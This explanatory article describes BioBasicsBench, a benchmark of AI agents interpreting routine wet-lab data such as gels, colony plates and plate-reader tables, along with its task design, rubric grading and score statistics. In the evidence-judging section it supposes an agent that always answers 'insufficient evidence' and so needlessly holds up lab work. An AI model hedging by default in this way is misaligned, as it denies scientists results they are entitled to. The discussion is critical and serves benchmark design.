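# BioBasicsBench: OpenAI's test of how AI agents read everyday wet-lab data

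## What BioBasicsBench is and the laboratory work it draws on

BioBasicsBench is a test of how well AI systems read everyday data from a biology laboratory. It consists of 100 routine tasks and appeared on 6 November 2026 with OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI in laboratories, OpenAI and Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes, compiled the tasks from real experiments. The AI system gets images of gels, photographs of bacterial plates, microscope images and instrument readings. It has to work out what they show, whether something went wrong, and whether the evidence is good enough to support the conclusion. OpenAI's strongest model in the test, GPT-6 Astra, earned about two thirds of the available credit.

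A wet lab is a laboratory where people run experiments on biological samples, using pipettes, tubes and reagents. In a dry lab, the work is simulation and data analysis on a computer. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, usually with tools. For example, it can open a file, write code to measure something in an image, check the result and try again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so that different models are tested in the same way.

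An answer about a messy experiment can be partly right, so graders often use a rubric, a list of the points an answer must contain, each worth a stated amount of credit. A rubric for a gel image might give one point for the length of the main band and another for noticing that the tube of pure water also produced a band. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a separate test of what experiment an agent would run next, used rubrics with 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task.

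### Why an enzyme company has this kind of data

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They work at mild temperatures and pressures, which makes them attractive to chemical manufacturers, but they are slow to develop. In its launch post, *Generative enzyme design for the chemical industry*, Ligo Biosciences put the cost of developing enzymes for drug manufacture at tens of millions of dollars and the time at several years. The usual method is to alter an existing enzyme. Ligo's three founders, who met in a synthetic biology laboratory at Oxford, set out to have AI models design new enzymes from scratch.

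A computer-designed protein has to be made and tested before anyone knows whether it works, so Ligo Biosciences lists testing hundreds of its designs in the wet lab as the last step of its process. Many such designs fail. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Biomatter raises $18 million to speed up AI enzyme design* (2026) describes an early study by the founders of another enzyme company, Biomatter, who used a generative model to design variants of malate dehydrogenase, an enzyme of cell metabolism. Of the 55 designs they tested, 13 dissolved properly and showed the expected activity. That study appeared in 2021 and covered a single enzyme, so it can't be used to estimate Ligo's success rate, but it gives an idea of how many failed designs an enzyme designer has to sort through. Each failed design takes about as much bench work as a successful one.

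The details vary between laboratories, but a technician testing one protein design usually copies the DNA that encodes the protein, checks that the copy is the right length, and inserts it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can carry. The plasmid goes into bacteria, which multiply and make the protein, and an instrument then measures whether the protein works. Nearly every step produces an image or a table of numbers that someone has to read before moving on to the next step.

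### Copying DNA and measuring its length

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies one chosen stretch of DNA. The technician mixes the sample with DNA building blocks, a heat-resistant copying enzyme (the polymerase) and two primers, which are short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of the stretch. A machine then cycles the temperature. At about 95 °C the two strands of the DNA come apart, at 50–65 °C the primers stick to their matching sites, and at about 72 °C the polymerase extends each primer into a full copy. A cycle can at most double the number of copies, so $N_0$ starting molecules become, after $n$ cycles,

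$$N = N_0(1+E)^n$$

where $E$ is the efficiency of the reaction and equals 1 when the doubling is perfect. Thirty perfect cycles turn one molecule into about 1.07 billion. With $E = 0.9$ the yield is about 230 million, less than a quarter of that.

The same arithmetic makes PCR easy to contaminate, because a stray DNA molecule from an earlier experiment, on a glove or in a bottle of water, can also be copied a billion times. Primers sometimes bind to a site that resembles their target, which gives a product of the wrong length, or to each other, which gives a very short one. Salt or cell debris can stop the polymerase. None of these problems is visible in the tube, which holds clear liquid whether or not the reaction worked.

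To see the product, the technician uses gel electrophoresis, which sorts DNA by length. The samples go into a row of small wells at one end of a slab of jelly, usually agarose, and an electric field pulls the negatively charged DNA towards the other end. Short pieces move through the gel's mesh faster than long ones. A dye makes the DNA glow, and the raw output is a photograph of a dark slab with bright bars, called bands, in parallel lanes.

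One lane holds a ladder, a mixture of fragments whose lengths the manufacturer states. Over the middle of the range, the distance $d$ that a fragment travels falls roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its length $L$:

$$d \approx a - b\log_{10} L$$

The ladder supplies $a$ and $b$ for that gel. Suppose its band of 1,000 base pairs (the rungs of the DNA double helix) sits 30 mm from the wells and its 500-base-pair band sits at 40 mm. An unknown band halfway between them, at 35 mm, is about 707 base pairs long rather than 750, because the scale is logarithmic. On this gel, an error of one millimetre shifts the estimate by about 7%, which is small enough to tell a 700-base-pair band from a 1,500-base-pair one but too large to tell 700 from 730.

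People who read gels learn with experience to allow for their flaws. Too much DNA in a lane gives a smear or a thick band that seems to have travelled too far. The middle of the gel can run warmer than the edges, which curves the bands into a "smile" so that lanes far from the ladder no longer line up with it. An intact plasmid is a tightly coiled ring and usually runs ahead of a straight piece of the same length, so comparing it with an ordinary ladder gives the wrong size. The photograph also doesn't show which sample went into each lane. That is recorded in a notebook or a file, and if someone flips the image left to right, the lanes still appear to match the record but the samples are in the wrong places. Even a perfect gel can't distinguish two fragments of equal length with quite different sequences.

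### Colonies on plates

When a technician mixes bacteria with a plasmid, only a small fraction take it up. To make those few easy to find, the plasmid also carries an antibiotic resistance gene, and the technician spreads the bacteria on a dish of nutrient jelly that contains the antibiotic. Cells without the plasmid die or fail to grow. Each survivor multiplies overnight into a colony, a visible dot of millions of cells that ideally all descend from a single one.

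The raw output is a photograph of a round dish with pale dots on it. Counting the dots gives an estimate of how many cells took up the plasmid:

$$\text{colonies per millilitre} = \frac{\text{colonies counted} \times \text{dilution factor}}{\text{volume spread in millilitres}}$$

If 0.1 ml of a thousandfold dilution gives 84 colonies, the original liquid held about 840,000 colony-forming cells per millilitre. Even if nobody miscounts, chance makes the count uncertain by roughly its square root, here about 9 colonies, or 11%. Important results can depend on counts like this. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had improved the efficiency of a molecular cloning protocol 79-fold, based on a comparison of colony counts with those from a baseline reaction. A gain that large would still be clear after some careless counting,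 but a gain of 15% might not be.

Colonies are easy to miscount. Two that touch look like one, glare from the plastic hides those at the rim, and bubbles or drops of condensation look like colonies. On a crowded plate, colonies merge into a continuous lawn, and many laboratories trust only plates with 30 to 300 colonies. Resistant colonies also break down the antibiotic around them, which can let tiny "satellite" colonies without the plasmid grow nearby. If the antibiotic was old and weak, cells without the plasmid grow all over the plate, making it useless even if it looks healthy.

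A colony on the correct plate shows that the cells carry a plasmid, but not that the plasmid carries the new gene, because plasmids often close up again without it. To check for the gene by colony PCR, the technician puts a little of each colony into a PCR tube with primers that match the plasmid on either side of the insertion site. If an empty plasmid gives a product of 300 base pairs and the gene is 900 base pairs long, a colony with the gene gives a band at 1,200. The reader of the gel has to tell the two patterns apart and also know which one means success, which depends on the design of the experiment and can't be worked out from the image alone.

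### Microscopes and plate readers

Researchers use microscopy to check what cells look like, whether they are alive, or where in them a fluorescent protein has ended up. The raw output is a grid of brightness values, often one grid per colour, which software renders as a picture. A common source of error is that much imaging software stretches the contrast of each picture separately, so two images can look equally bright when one sample glows ten times as strongly as the other. Poor focus, uneven lighting, dust, and dyes that fade under the lamp also make images harder to interpret, and readers can't tell how large anything is without a scale bar or the instrument's settings.

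A plate reader measures many small samples at once. The samples sit in a plastic plate with, typically, 96 wells in 8 rows of 12, and the instrument records how much light each well absorbs or gives off, once or repeatedly over time. The raw output is a table of numbers. For absorbance the governing relation is the Beer–Lambert law,

$$A = \varepsilon c l$$

where $A$ is the absorbance, $c$ the concentration of the absorbing substance, $l$ the length of the light's path through the liquid and $\varepsilon$ a constant of the substance. Malate dehydrogenase is a convenient example, because as it works it makes or uses up NADH, a small molecule that absorbs ultraviolet light at 340 nanometres with $\varepsilon$ = 6,220 per molar per centimetre. If the absorbance rises by 0.0622 a minute over a path of 1 cm, the enzyme is making 10 micromoles of NADH per litre each minute. In a plate the path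 depends on how full the well is. If it is really half a centimetre, the true rate is 20, and an analyst who forgets this is wrong by a factor of two with no odd-looking number to give the mistake away.

Bubbles scatter the light, outer wells dry out faster than inner ones, and a missed pipetting step leaves a well short of a reagent. Many instruments are also unreliable at the top of the scale, near an absorbance of 3, because only a thousandth of the light reaches the detector. As with gels, the readings can't be interpreted without the plate map, which records what is in each well.

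### Controls

Most of these faults can produce a result that looks perfectly good. The main defence is the control, a sample whose outcome the experimenter knows in advance. A positive control ought to give the signal, and if it doesn't, the procedure failed. A negative control ought to give none, and if it does, something other than the thing under test can cause the signal. For a PCR that looks for a particular gene, the positive control is DNA known to contain the gene and the negative control is water. The same lane of the same gel then supports quite different conclusions:

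| Unknown sample | Positive control | Negative control | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band | Band | No band | The gene is probably there |
| Band | Band | Band | None, since contamination could explain the band |
| No band | Band | No band | The gene is probably absent, or too scarce to detect |
| No band | No band | No band | None, since the reaction itself failed |

When the results are counts, the size of the difference from the control matters. Suppose a control plate, made without the new gene, has 79 colonies, compared with 84 on the earlier plate. Those 79 colonies carry empty plasmids that closed up again or were never opened. The difference of 5 is well within the chance variation of about 13 expected between two such counts, so the 84 colonies are no evidence that the gene went into any of the plasmids.

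A negative control also has to match the sample in everything except the thing under test. The bacterium *E. coli*, a standard host for making proteins, has its own malate dehydrogenase. If a new version of the enzyme is tested in a crude extract of these cells and compared with plain buffer, the extract will show activity even if the new version is inactive. The right comparison is an extract from the same bacteria carrying an empty plasmid.

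This problem has already occurred in AI systems that run experiments. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, described a Google research prototype in which AI agents design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot and revise the designs. In a screen involving the muscle protein myoglobin, the system mistook a molecule for an improvement until a control showed that it did not really recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

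### Why OpenAI used raw data

OpenAI says it built the benchmark because scientists deal daily with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. It argues that tests built on the charts and images of scientific papers may miss this ambiguity. Some of its researchers had made a related complaint in an earlier benchmark, *LifeSciBench*, where Liu, Ho and colleagues wrote that biology questions for AI are typically narrow and test only knowledge, while real work is often ambiguous.

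The argument about papers has considerable merit. A published gel is often the cleanest of several. The researchers have cropped it, labelled the lanes and written a caption that states the result, and they probably would not have published it if the positive control had failed. A model can therefore do well on such images partly by assuming that the experiment worked, which is a poor assumption at the bench. Giving one model the raw and published versions of the same gels would directly test how much this inflates scores.

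A test built on finished experiments is also less expensive to run. As DeepTech深科技 points out, a computer can run a program or check a formal proof by itself, but finding out whether a molecule works usually means preparing and measuring samples, which takes time and materials. BioBasicsBench uses experiments that have already been done, so any number of models can read the same gels and plates without further lab work.

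## What the 100 tasks give an agent and ask of it

OpenAI and Ligo needed 100 test items made from records of finished experiments. These records make poor test questions as they stand, because the notebook page often has the conclusion written beside the gel, the image file may be called "clone 4 good", and the person who ran the experiment remembers things that nobody wrote down. To turn a record into a test item, someone has to remove the answer, leave enough context to reach it, and decide what a competent reader would conclude.

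### From laboratory record to test item

Reilly and colleagues describe a five-step way of doing this for LabBench. They search a laboratory's archive for recorded decisions and the evidence behind each one. They assemble the records that existed when each decision was made, and withhold the lab's interpretation and its decision. They write a rubric from what the lab decided, rework any task that a solver passes trivially, and have biologists verify every task.

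The tasks in BioBasicsBench are about what data mean and those in LabBench are about what to do next, but the makers of both had to choose what information to withhold. For example, a task might include a photograph of a colony PCR gel with one lane for each of ten colonies. Nobody could pick the right colony from the photograph alone. If the prompt adds that good colonies give a band at 1,200 base pairs, the task is easy, because the agent only has to find bands at that height. If the prompt instead provides the plasmid's sequence and the primers, the task is fairly hard, because the agent has to work out the expected fragment lengths before it looks at the gel.

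The fourth step, which Reilly and colleagues call hardening, reworks whatever a solver finds easy. This makes the set of tasks harder than the archive it came from, so a LabBench score doesn't estimate how often an agent would decide well in an ordinary month at that laboratory. The same could be true of BioBasicsBench, whose tasks OpenAI calls routine. Its average score is a rough guide to routine work if the team took tasks more or less as they came, but it understates how well models would do on such work if the team favoured tasks that models got wrong.

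The reference answer sometimes comes from a later experiment. A technician who picks colony 4 from the gel will normally have its plasmid sequenced, which shows whether the gene is there, however anyone read the gel. Colony 4 may turn out to carry the gene even though its lane was too faint to call, and an agent that sensibly declined to call it would then disagree with the reference. The task's author has to decide whether the correct answer is what was true of the colony or what the image could support. What the image could support seems the better choice for a benchmark about judging evidence.

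A colony count usually can't be checked against a later experiment, so the best available reference is a careful human count. Two careful people seldom get the same number from a crowded plate, and a fair task therefore needs to accept answers within some range of the reference. In LabBench, the reference is the decision the lab actually made, but the lab may have been wrong or may have picked one of several sensible options.

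For LifeSciBench, its broader biology benchmark of June 2026, OpenAI accepted either a verifiable answer or a strong expert consensus. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), 173 scientists with doctoral-level training and industry experience wrote the 750 tasks. Accepted tasks went through an average of six rounds of automated review and at least two rounds of expert review, and at least 90% of the reviewers in the relevant field had to agree. Another 453 experts, who had written none of the tasks, then rated the finished set, with 96.5% agreement that the tasks were well grounded and answerable. These figures are for LifeSciBench only and don't show how many people checked the tasks in BioBasicsBench.

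A consensus rule like this makes it harder to include ambiguous data. If reviewers vote on an answer, 90% agreement means unanimity on any panel of fewer than ten, so the gels that experienced people disagree about are the most likely to be excluded. An ambiguous task can still pass if everyone agrees that the evidence is insufficient. One LifeSciBench reviewer praised a task for having a single correct core interpretation while still distinguishing better answers by "how carefully they bound the uncertainty".

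### What the agent receives and hands back

BioBasicsBench spreads only 100 tasks over gels, plates, microscope images and instrument readings, so a score for any single kind of data would be uncertain. OpenAI gave the same warning about a LifeSciBench category with only nine tasks.

The experiments are over before the agent starts, so it can't run the gel again or prepare a fresh control. DeepTech深科技 describes a three-level scheme from the team behind AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a benchmark in which models direct automated laboratories. At the observation level, a model interprets existing experimental data. At the simulation level, it proposes and adjusts plans in a digital environment. At the physical level, real instruments carry out the plans. BioBasicsBench fits the observation level. When its data are inadequate, an agent can at most identify what is missing.

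Tools matter a good deal even for reading a photograph. If a dish 90 mm wide spans 3,600 pixels, a colony half a millimetre across is 20 pixels wide. If software shrinks the picture so that the dish spans 900 pixels before the model receives it, the colony is 5 pixels wide and hard to tell from a speck of dust. An agent that can crop the original file can recover the detail by viewing one part of the dish at a time.

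An agent that can write code may also count colonies with a program. Such a program usually converts the photograph to greyscale, blanks out everything beyond the rim of the dish, keeps the pixels brighter than some threshold, joins neighbouring bright pixels into blobs, and counts the blobs of a plausible size. Two touching colonies form one blob, which the program can catch by checking for blobs with about twice the normal area. Reflections also form blobs, but area is less useful for detecting them. It is therefore sensible to mark every counted colony and look at the photograph again. An OpenAI illustration reproduced by DeepTech深科技 shows two visible colonies that GPT-6 Astra had left unmarked, so the agent evidently produced a marked-up image for that task.

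A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it, and it can affect the outcome. Reilly and colleagues ran each model in its own vendor's harness. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 41%, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus about 35. Because the harnesses differed, it's hard to know how much of the difference in speed is due to the models. The AISLE team ran every model in the same harness, which makes the comparison cleaner, though that harness may suit some models better than others.

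DeepTech深科技 describes two tasks, both among OpenAI's recorded failures. In one, the agent had to choose a colony based on a colony PCR gel, and in the other it had to report a number of colonies. Both call for short answers that a grader can compare with a reference. An agent that guesses among eight colonies, one of them correct, will be right one time in eight. A number is much harder to guess, but a single mistake makes it wrong. On LifeSciBench, where answers are free text, the best model in OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of all tasks but only 14.8% of those that called for a number. OpenAI thought stricter grading might explain some of the gap, and noted that laboratories often need outputs exact enough to use directly.

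### Reading the data

The examples from here on are invented, and they show what is involved in reading the data, spotting errors and judging the evidence.

Reading sounds like the simplest of the three, and often it does come down to looking carefully. But most laboratory images come with conventions that a reader has to know. A technician who wants to know how many living cells a flask contains mixes a sample with an equal volume of trypan blue, a dye that gets into dead cells and stains them. The mixture goes under a microscope in a counting chamber, a glass slide with an engraved grid. The liquid in the chamber is 0.1 mm deep, so a grid square of 1 mm by 1 mm holds one ten-thousandth of a millilitre. Suppose the image covers four such squares and shows 184 clear cells and 28 blue ones. The concentration of living cells in the flask is

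$$\frac{184}{4} \times 10{,}000 \times 2 = 920{,}000 \text{ per millilitre}$$

where the factor of 2 allows for the dye. About 87% of the cells are alive.

An agent that fails to account for the dye reports 460,000, which is wrong but believable. Cells that lie on a grid line can also cause errors. By convention, the reader counts those on the top and left edges of a square and ignores those on the bottom and right, so that a cell on a shared line isn't counted twice. If 15 clear cells lie on the excluded edges, an agent that includes them overcounts by 8%. Some of the apparent cells may also be debris, which the agent can recognise only by shape and size.

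Mistakes like these carry through to everything that depends on them. According to OpenAI, 79% of the LifeSciBench tasks take more than one step of reasoning or decision, and the average is four. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four steps right only 81% of the time.

### Spotting errors

To find an error, an agent has to know what the data would look like if everything had gone well. In a plate reader experiment, for example, a technician might add the last reagent to a 96-well plate with an eight-channel pipette, which fills one column of eight wells at a time, one tip for each row. If the fifth tip is loose and draws up too little liquid, the reading for every well in row E will be about half that of the wells above and below it.

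How the agent should interpret this depends on the plate map. Suppose each column holds a different enzyme design, repeated in all eight rows. Row E then holds the fifth repeat of all twelve designs, and there is no biological reason for that repeat to be half as active as the others in every design. The pipette is the most likely cause, and the agent can set row E aside and use the remaining seven repeats.

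Now suppose each row holds one design, repeated twelve times. The same numbers could then mean either that design E is half as active as its neighbours or that the fifth tip was loose. Every repeat of design E used the fifth tip, and no other design did, so no analysis of this plate can separate the two explanations. The close agreement among the twelve repeats doesn't help, because a loose tip would affect them all. The technician would have to run the plate again with the designs in different rows. An agent that only read the numbers and averaged them correctly would miss the problem.

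The wording of the prompt matters more for this demand than for the other two. An agent asked "what went wrong with this plate?" already knows that something did, but a scientist usually just hands over a file and wants a result. Reilly and colleagues wrote their LabBench prompts without pointing to what was important in the records, and found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that agents had the knowledge they had failed to use. A benchmark that named the suspect row would therefore test agents' knowledge without testing whether they apply it unprompted.

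A test of error-spotting also needs data with nothing wrong in them, since otherwise an agent could do well by flagging everything. If an agent checks 100 plates, 10 of them faulty, and flags 90% of the faulty plates and 20% of the sound ones, it raises 9 correct alarms and 18 false ones. A technician who follows up all 27 finds a real fault one time in three, and will probably soon stop reading the alarms.

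### Deciding whether the evidence supports a conclusion

An agent can read the data correctly, find no mistake in the procedure, and still draw a conclusion that the experiment doesn't support. Suppose a laboratory tests a new enzyme that should turn a colourless starting material into a coloured product. The plate reader measures the colour as absorbance, in three wells:

| Well | Contents | Absorbance |
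|---|---|---|
| Sample | Buffer, starting material, enzyme | 0.52 |
| Blank | Buffer only | 0.08 |
| No-enzyme control | Buffer, starting material | 0.49 |

The agent has to say whether the enzyme is active. Subtracting the blank is standard practice because the plastic and the buffer absorb a little light. This gives 0.52 − 0.08 = 0.44 for the sample with enzyme and 0.49 − 0.08 = 0.41 for the control without it. The 0.44 looks like strong activity on its own, but about 93% of that signal is there without any enzyme, and the enzyme can account for at most the remaining 0.03.

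Whether 0.03 means anything depends on how much the readings vary, and a single reading of each well gives no information about that. Suppose the laboratory knows from earlier work that identical reactions differ with a standard deviation $s$ of about 0.02. With $n$ separate reactions of each kind, the standard error of the difference between sample and control is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

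For single wells this is 0.028, nearly as large as the difference. If the technician ran three reactions of each kind and got the same averages and spread, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.015 to 0.075, which includes zero. With eight of each, it would run from about 0.009 to 0.051, and the laboratory could reasonably say that the enzyme has some activity, but hardly that it is strongly active. These have to be separate reactions, because reading the same well eight times would only measure how steady the instrument is.

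So the data don't show that the enzyme is active, but they don't show that it is dead either, which an agent could easily conclude. The control may be high because the starting material breaks down into the coloured product by itself, or because it was coloured from the beginning. Or the technician may have put enzyme into the control well by accident, in which case the enzyme could be working very well. Readings taken every minute would help to narrow this down. A starting material that was coloured all along gives a high, flat line from the first minute. Spontaneous breakdown and an accidental dose of enzyme both give a climbing line, so the technician would also need a freshly prepared control to tell them apart. A good answer would give the 0.03, decline to call the enzyme active or inactive, and ask for a new control and replicates.

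An agent that is always cautious would get this example right, which is a weakness if all the tasks are like it. If the control read 0.10 instead of 0.49, the enzyme would account for 0.42, about fifteen times the standard error for single wells. A scientist would still want a repeat before publishing but would keep working with the enzyme in the meantime, so an agent that again answered "insufficient evidence" would hold up the work needlessly. A pair of tasks with the same sample and blank but different controls would separate agents that use the control from agents that hedge by default.

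### Public and private tasks

OpenAI has made at least some of the task material public, since the picture of the unmarked colonies comes from one of its plates. Published tasks let outsiders check whether a reference answer is right and whether the prompt contained enough context to reach it. Such checks are valuable when the company that builds a benchmark also sells the models at the top of it. But public tasks end up in training data, and a later model may then recall the colony count for a plate instead of counting the colonies.

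Reilly and colleagues kept their 20 LabBench tasks private and built them from laboratory data that models are unlikely to have encountered on the open internet. BioBasicsBench uses unpublished experiments, which give it some of the same protection as long as the images and their answers stay off the web. A common compromise is to publish a few sample tasks and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then judge the style of the questions, but they cannot check the quality of the remaining reference answers.

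## How answers are scored and how models did

DeepTech深科技 reported that GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points on BioBasicsBench, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, earned 43.8%. Both ran at "xhigh" reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model may think before it answers. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. It's harder to say how useful a model that scores 66.7% would be in the lab, because that depends on which parts of an answer earn points.

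### Points, averages and passes

A score given as a share of available points normally means partial credit. If an agent earns $p_i$ of the $m_i$ points on task $i$, the usual average over $n$ tasks is

$$\text{average score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

and here $n$ is 100. The two scores are consistent with partial credit, since neither is a whole number. An agent that tried each of 100 tasks once, and got each one simply right or wrong, could score 66% or 67% but nothing in between.

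This formula gives every task the same weight, however many points it carries. The alternative is to divide total points earned by total points available. If an agent earns 2 of 2 points on a colony count and 3 of 10 on a gel, the formula gives 65%, and pooling the points gives 42%. An "average share of available points" could describe either method, though equal weighting is the more natural reading. The choice matters only if some tasks carry many more points than others. It would make almost no difference in LabBench, where every task has 20 to 22 criteria.

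A pass rate, another kind of score, is the share of tasks on which an answer reaches a threshold, which is 70% of the points in LifeSciBench. Two invented tasks, one about a gel and one about a plate, each worth 10 points, show how far a pass rate can differ from an average. Agent A reads the bands and numbers correctly on both tasks but ignores the controls, so its conclusions are wrong. Agent B gets everything right on the gel but misreads the plate map and gets almost everything wrong on the plate.

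| | Gel task | Plate task | Average score | Pass rate at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0% |
| Agent B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 55% | 50% |

A technician who checks every conclusion anyway would probably prefer agent A, because its readings save some work on both tasks. Someone who only wants the conclusions gets one correct answer from B and none from A.

Astra's average score of 66.7% on BioBasicsBench can't be compared with the pass rates that OpenAI gives for its other biology benchmarks, because that average is compatible with almost any pass rate. With a pass mark of 70%, the pass rate would be 0% if every answer earned exactly 66.7% of its points, but 95% if 95 out of 100 answers earned exactly 70% and the other five earned almost nothing.

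Some answers in LabBench earned a fair amount of credit but still got the main decision wrong. Reilly and colleagues reran Astra, with a one-sentence hint, on five tasks where every agent had gotten the main decision wrong. On one, about which RNA transcripts might code for proteins, Astra had earned 50% without the hint.

Another of the five was about preparing DNA for sequencing. The agents had to choose how much of a DNA-cutting enzyme to use and for how long, based on traces showing the sizes of the resulting fragments. All five agents chose the condition with the larger main peak and overlooked a broad shoulder of uncut DNA beside it. With a hint to judge the whole size distribution, Astra chose the condition the laboratory had used. Its score rose only from 35% to 40%, a net gain of about one criterion, although its answer had gone from useless to correct for the laboratory's purposes.

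The same thing could happen in BioBasicsBench. An agent that reads a colony PCR gel correctly but picks the wrong colony might earn most of the points or none, depending on how the rubric divides them. Astra could have scored 66.7% while reaching many wrong conclusions if most of the points are for reading the data, whereas if most are for the conclusion, it reached the right one on roughly two thirds of the tasks.

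### What can go wrong in grading

A program can grade a colony count, but free-text answers require a scientist or, more cheaply, another AI model that awards points using the rubric. DeepTech深科技 reports the scores but doesn't say who or what graded the answers.

OpenAI itself says in *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) that scores from standard rubric grading vary with the choice of grading model and the length of the answers. GeneBench-Pro, a test of 129 computational biology problems, avoids both weaknesses, according to OpenAI, by using simulated data. The builders wrote the process that generates the data, so they know the right answer exactly and a program can check it.

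Longer answers can score higher because a rubric usually gives credit for particular statements. Suppose a gel has a band in the water control and the rubric gives a point for mentioning contamination. An agent that lists contamination, a loading mistake, a bad ladder and a flipped image would get the point without working out which one happened. Rubric writers can guard against this by deducting points for wrong claims or requiring the agent to choose one explanation. Simulated data wouldn't suit BioBasicsBench, which is meant to test models on raw images.

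Grading errors can shrink the measured difference between two models. Suppose a grader wrongly withholds 5% of the points that answers deserve and wrongly awards 5% of the points that they don't. A model that deserves 70% then gets 68%, and one that deserves 44% gets about 45%, so the true gap of 26 points shrinks to about 23. If BioBasicsBench's grader made only random mistakes like these, Astra's real lead over Sol would be somewhat larger than the reported one.

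Consistent bias in the grader is more of a concern. If Astra writes longer answers than Sol, a grader that rewards length would score Astra higher even if its biology were no better. The usual check is to have scientists grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and to see how often they agree with the grader.

### Astra's lead over Sol

The two models are close in age. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol for biological misuse, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model was released to a limited set of trusted organizations on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document for the newer model, is dated 3 September 2026, about ten weeks later.

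Astra, the newer model, scored 22.9 percentage points higher than Sol. It missed 33.3% of the points, about 41% fewer than the 56.2% Sol missed. If a later model cut the remaining losses by the same proportion, it would score about 80%. But the points Astra still misses are probably harder overall than those it has gained since Sol, and some may be impossible to earn because the reference answer is wrong or the image is too poor.

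An average doesn't show whether the improvement came from reading images, spotting errors or judging evidence. LabBench gives some idea of where Astra is strong, although Reilly and colleagues did not test Sol. They sorted their 406 criteria by skill. Astra met 56% of the criteria about what a measurement means, 51% of those about how much a piece of evidence establishes, 45% of those about reading quantities, and 37% of those about confounding factors and data quality.

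These results make it plausible that Astra is worse at noticing what is wrong with data than at interpreting them, but LabBench is too small to establish this. The last figure comes from only 27 criteria, of which Astra met 10. Its margin of error is about 18 points either way if the criteria are treated as independent. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, met 14 of the same 27.

According to DeepTech深科技, OpenAI says that the higher score doesn't mean Astra can make reliable judgements in the laboratory, and that the model still needs to improve at interpreting images, checking controls and using the experimental context.

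### How much reasoning effort matters

At a higher effort setting, a model might work out the expected fragment lengths before looking at a gel, try a second way of counting, or recheck its conclusion. This takes more time and computing, so a laboratory that handles hundreds of images a day may prefer a lower setting.

Scores may be much lower at the lower setting. On GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI found that Sol's pass rate was below 10% at the lowest reasoning level and 28.7% at the highest, rising to 31.5% with "Pro mode" also on.

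Extra reasoning probably helps less on BioBasicsBench than on GeneBench-Pro. Reviewers estimated that a typical GeneBench-Pro problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours, and each problem requires a chain of decisions in which an early mistake spoils the later steps. A person can read a routine gel in minutes. Extra reasoning helps an agent work through the logic of an experiment and gives it time to crop an image and look again, but it can't restore detail that was lost when software shrank the photograph.

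Two models set to xhigh may do different amounts of reasoning, because the setting may work differently in each. OpenAI reports that Sol solved nearly six times as many GeneBench-Pro problems as GPT-5.2, an earlier model, while using about two thirds as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A newer model can score much higher with less reasoning, and the same may be true of Astra and Sol on BioBasicsBench.

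Models that took longer didn't reliably score better across companies either. In LabBench, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took a median of 13 minutes per task and met 18.4% of the criteria, less than half the share Astra met in 5 minutes.

### How precise a 100-task score is

The 100 tasks are a sample of those that OpenAI and Ligo could have written. A different hundred would have produced somewhat different scores, even with the same models and the same grader. The size of this uncertainty depends on how much a model's score varies from task to task. If the standard deviation is 35 percentage points, which is an assumption, the 95% margin on one average is

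$$1.96 \times \frac{35}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 6.9 \text{ points}$$

Astra's score would then be anywhere from about 60% to 74% and Sol's from 37% to 51%.

The margin can't be much larger than the assumed variation implies, because scores vary most when every answer earns either all of its points or none. With an average of 66.7%, all-or-nothing scoring would give a standard deviation of about 47 points and a margin of about 9. If the scores vary less than assumed, the margin is smaller. Reilly and colleagues give a 95% interval of 34% to 48% for Astra's LabBench score of 40.8%, from 20 tasks. If that interval reflects variation between tasks, the standard deviation is only about 16 points, and 100 such tasks would give a margin of about 3. LabBench scores probably vary less because each is an average over 20 or more criteria, whereas scoring for a task that requires only a colony count is closer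 to all or nothing.

If a quarter of the tasks were about gels, the margin of error on the gel score would be about 14 points under the same assumption. A 10-point gain on gels from one model to another could then easily be due to chance.

Comparing two models task by task gives a more precise result than comparing their averages as though they came from separate tests. Some tasks are hard for every model. If the sample happens to include a lot of blurred gels, both models score lower, but the difference between them hardly changes. The analyst therefore takes the difference in score on each task and works out how much those differences vary. Their standard deviation is

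$$s_d = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_S^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_S}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_S$ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores and $r$ is the correlation between them across tasks. With both at 35 points and no correlation, $s_d$ is about 49 and the margin on the difference is 9.7 points. With a correlation of 0.5, $s_d$ is 35 and the margin is 6.9. Without pairing, the same precision would require twice as many tasks.

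A correlation of that size is realistic. In LabBench, all five agents missed the same 182 of the 406 criteria, and all five met another 31. If each agent had succeeded at its own overall rate, independently of the others, there would have been about 59 criteria that all five missed and only one that all five met. The full counts give an average correlation of about 0.5 between two agents on single criteria, though the figure for whole tasks could be different.

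Astra's 22.9-point lead over Sol doesn't depend on any of this. Even if every answer were scored all or nothing and the two models succeeded on sets of tasks that overlapped as little as their averages allow, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points, which is smaller than the lead.

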